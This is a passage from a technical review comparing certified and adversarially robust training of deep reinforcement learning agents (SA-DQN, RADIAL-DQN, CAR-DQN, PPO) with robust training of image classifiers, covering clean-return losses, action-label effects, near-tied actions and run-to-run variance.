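Over-regularization by loose bounds has the best support. SA-DQN failed on BankHeist with interval bounds, and on Freeway it lost far more when it trained with bounds than against attacks. However, less regularization did not always raise clean return. The CAR-DQN group retrained RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner with three margins and got these clean returns, listed beside the ones from the RADIAL paper:

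| Margin fraction | RADIAL paper | CAR-DQN group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20,385 | 14,678 |
| 0.5 | 44,495 | 46,224 |
| 0.75 | 4,870 | 3,992 |

Excessive regularization would explain the collapse at 0.75. But return also drops at 0.25, whereas the clean accuracy of classifiers rises as the interval-bound loss is given less weight. Two groups found the same pattern, so the drop is probably caused by the weaker margin itself on this game rather than by an unlucky run, though neither group explains why.

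None of the agents discussed here use the classifier remedy of propagating bounds through a small box around an attacked input. Wu and Vorobeychik come closest, training first with bounds and then with attacks. On BankHeist, this raised the return at 15/255 from 228.5 to 961.5 and lowered clean return by less than 1%. Training on both at once, as AD-CERT does, would be a natural next experiment.

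### The agent's own action as the label

Robust training protects the supplied label in a classifier, but SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN protect the agent's current choice of action. The CAR-DQN group argue that when this choice is wrong, it can push training in the wrong direction, and they give this as one reason for RADIAL-DQN's lower clean returns.

Classifiers have a similar problem, because the TRADES penalty also uses the network's own output and so keeps a wrong label stable. The other term in the loss corrects the mistake. For a classifier, that term contains the true label of every training image, but for a DQN it contains a reward and the network's own estimate of future return, so a correction can take many updates.

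The experiments don't isolate this effect. CAR-DQN, which uses no action as a label, kept more clean return than RADIAL-DQN at every training budget on RoadRunner, but it also lacks the margin and uses a smaller batch size. SA-DQN trained against attacks lost almost no clean return on Freeway, even though it uses its own actions as labels. Two methods copy another network's actions. RS-DQN did badly on Pong, while SortRL avoided most of RADIAL-PPO's drop in clean return on ProcGen training levels, but SortRL also has a different network design. One could test the effect by giving RADIAL-DQN the actions of a strong, frozen agent as labels and changing nothing else.

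AD-CERT suggests that such a teacher could help in another way too. With an ordinary label, the classification loss keeps falling as the gap between the right output and the others grows, however large the gap already is. With a teacher's probabilities, the loss is lowest at a particular gap. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog", the ideal gap between those outputs is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. An inflated gap does no harm by itself in a classifier, whose outputs have no units, but it distorts a Q-network's estimates of return. A fixed margin is therefore a worse choice for a DQN than for a classifier.

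### Small mistakes and fatal ones

Every wrong label costs a classifier the same. An agent's mistakes have different prices, which a standard identity makes precise:

$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\bigl(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The left side is the return that the policy π loses compared with the best policy. At each state π visits, the right side adds the difference between the value of the best available action and the value of the action the agent took, which is zero if that action is tied for best.

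In the Freeway example with a crossing 50 steps away, a moment's hesitation loses 0.006 points, so a hundred such mistakes would lose at most 0.6. A robot's mistake can reduce the return far more. If a change in the policy adds a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, only 37% of robots finish a 1,000-step episode, and the average episode lasts about 632 steps. A clean error rate of 0.1% would be negligible in a classifier, but here it removes more than a third of the return.

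Near-ties therefore put many states close to a change of action, which makes proofs harder to obtain, but they also mean that such a change reduces return only slightly. Both effects occur in Pong. Its usual version has six actions, but the "fire" button does nothing during a rally, so the six reduce to three. This would help explain why RADIAL-DQN's uncertified steps there did no harm.

The CAR-DQN theory treats states with several best actions as so rare that they form an empty set in practice. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* states this in a remark, without measurements. Pong is a counterexample, because every best action there has an equally good duplicate. The consistency assumption could still hold in Pong, because the duplicates stay tied when the frame changes slightly. But the theorem's estimate of how many states violate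 the assumption is useless for Pong, because it counts every state within ε of a tie, and every state in Pong has one. Nobody has measured how often actions are nearly tied in the other games, or how the loss from certified training depends on it.

### Data that the agent collects itself

An agent that plays badly learns from its own bad games, whereas a classifier's mistakes don't change its training set. The clearest evidence of a difference comes from plain adversarial training. The PGD-trained classifier at 2/255 kept 88.67% clean accuracy, about one percentage point below the same design trained on unperturbed images. PPO on Hopper lost almost all of its return when an attacker perturbed every training step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences from supervised learning don't transfer reliably without a theory for the new setting.

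Their own agents avoid most of this problem because they gather data on accurate observations. A weaker form of the feedback remains, because a robustness term that makes the policy worse also makes its experience worse. The CAR-DQN group noticed that RADIAL-DQN's clean return on RoadRunner fell particularly around 0.5 million steps into robust training. If the budget grew steadily over the first 4 million steps, it was only an eighth of its final size by then, so strict bounds are unlikely to have caused the drop.

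In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, the same group suspected that RADIAL's larger batch size (128, against 16 or 32 for the other methods) or its loose bounds caused a similar instability on other games, but they tested neither explanation. Training two copies of an agent with the same robustness term, one on its own games and the other on games recorded by a standard agent, could separate the effect of the feedback from that of the loss itself.

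### Room for improvement and variation between runs

Some certified agents earn a higher clean return than standard agents, but classifiers show no similar gain in clean accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies at least 90% of images correctly, which leaves little for a regularizer to improve. Standard agents are often much further from optimal play. On Pong and Freeway, where a standard DQN already scores about as high as any of these agents, no certified agent improved on it. The gains came on RoadRunner, Hopper and Humanoid, where the standard agent scored lower than other agents. An agent can therefore gain from better training and lose from the robustness requirement in the same run, and clean return measures only the net effect.

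Chance also affects the two fields differently. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 79% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The 10.7-point loss at 2/255 is more than 25 times that error. Variation between training runs adds to the error, but losses of this size recur across methods and research groups.

For agents, the variation between training runs is often as large as the loss in clean return. The standard deviation between Keshari's six PPO agents on new CoinRun levels was about 14% of their mean return. If that were typical, it would take about 60 runs of each method for a 5% difference in clean return to reach two standard errors. The largest comparison on robots used 17 agents per method, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10%.
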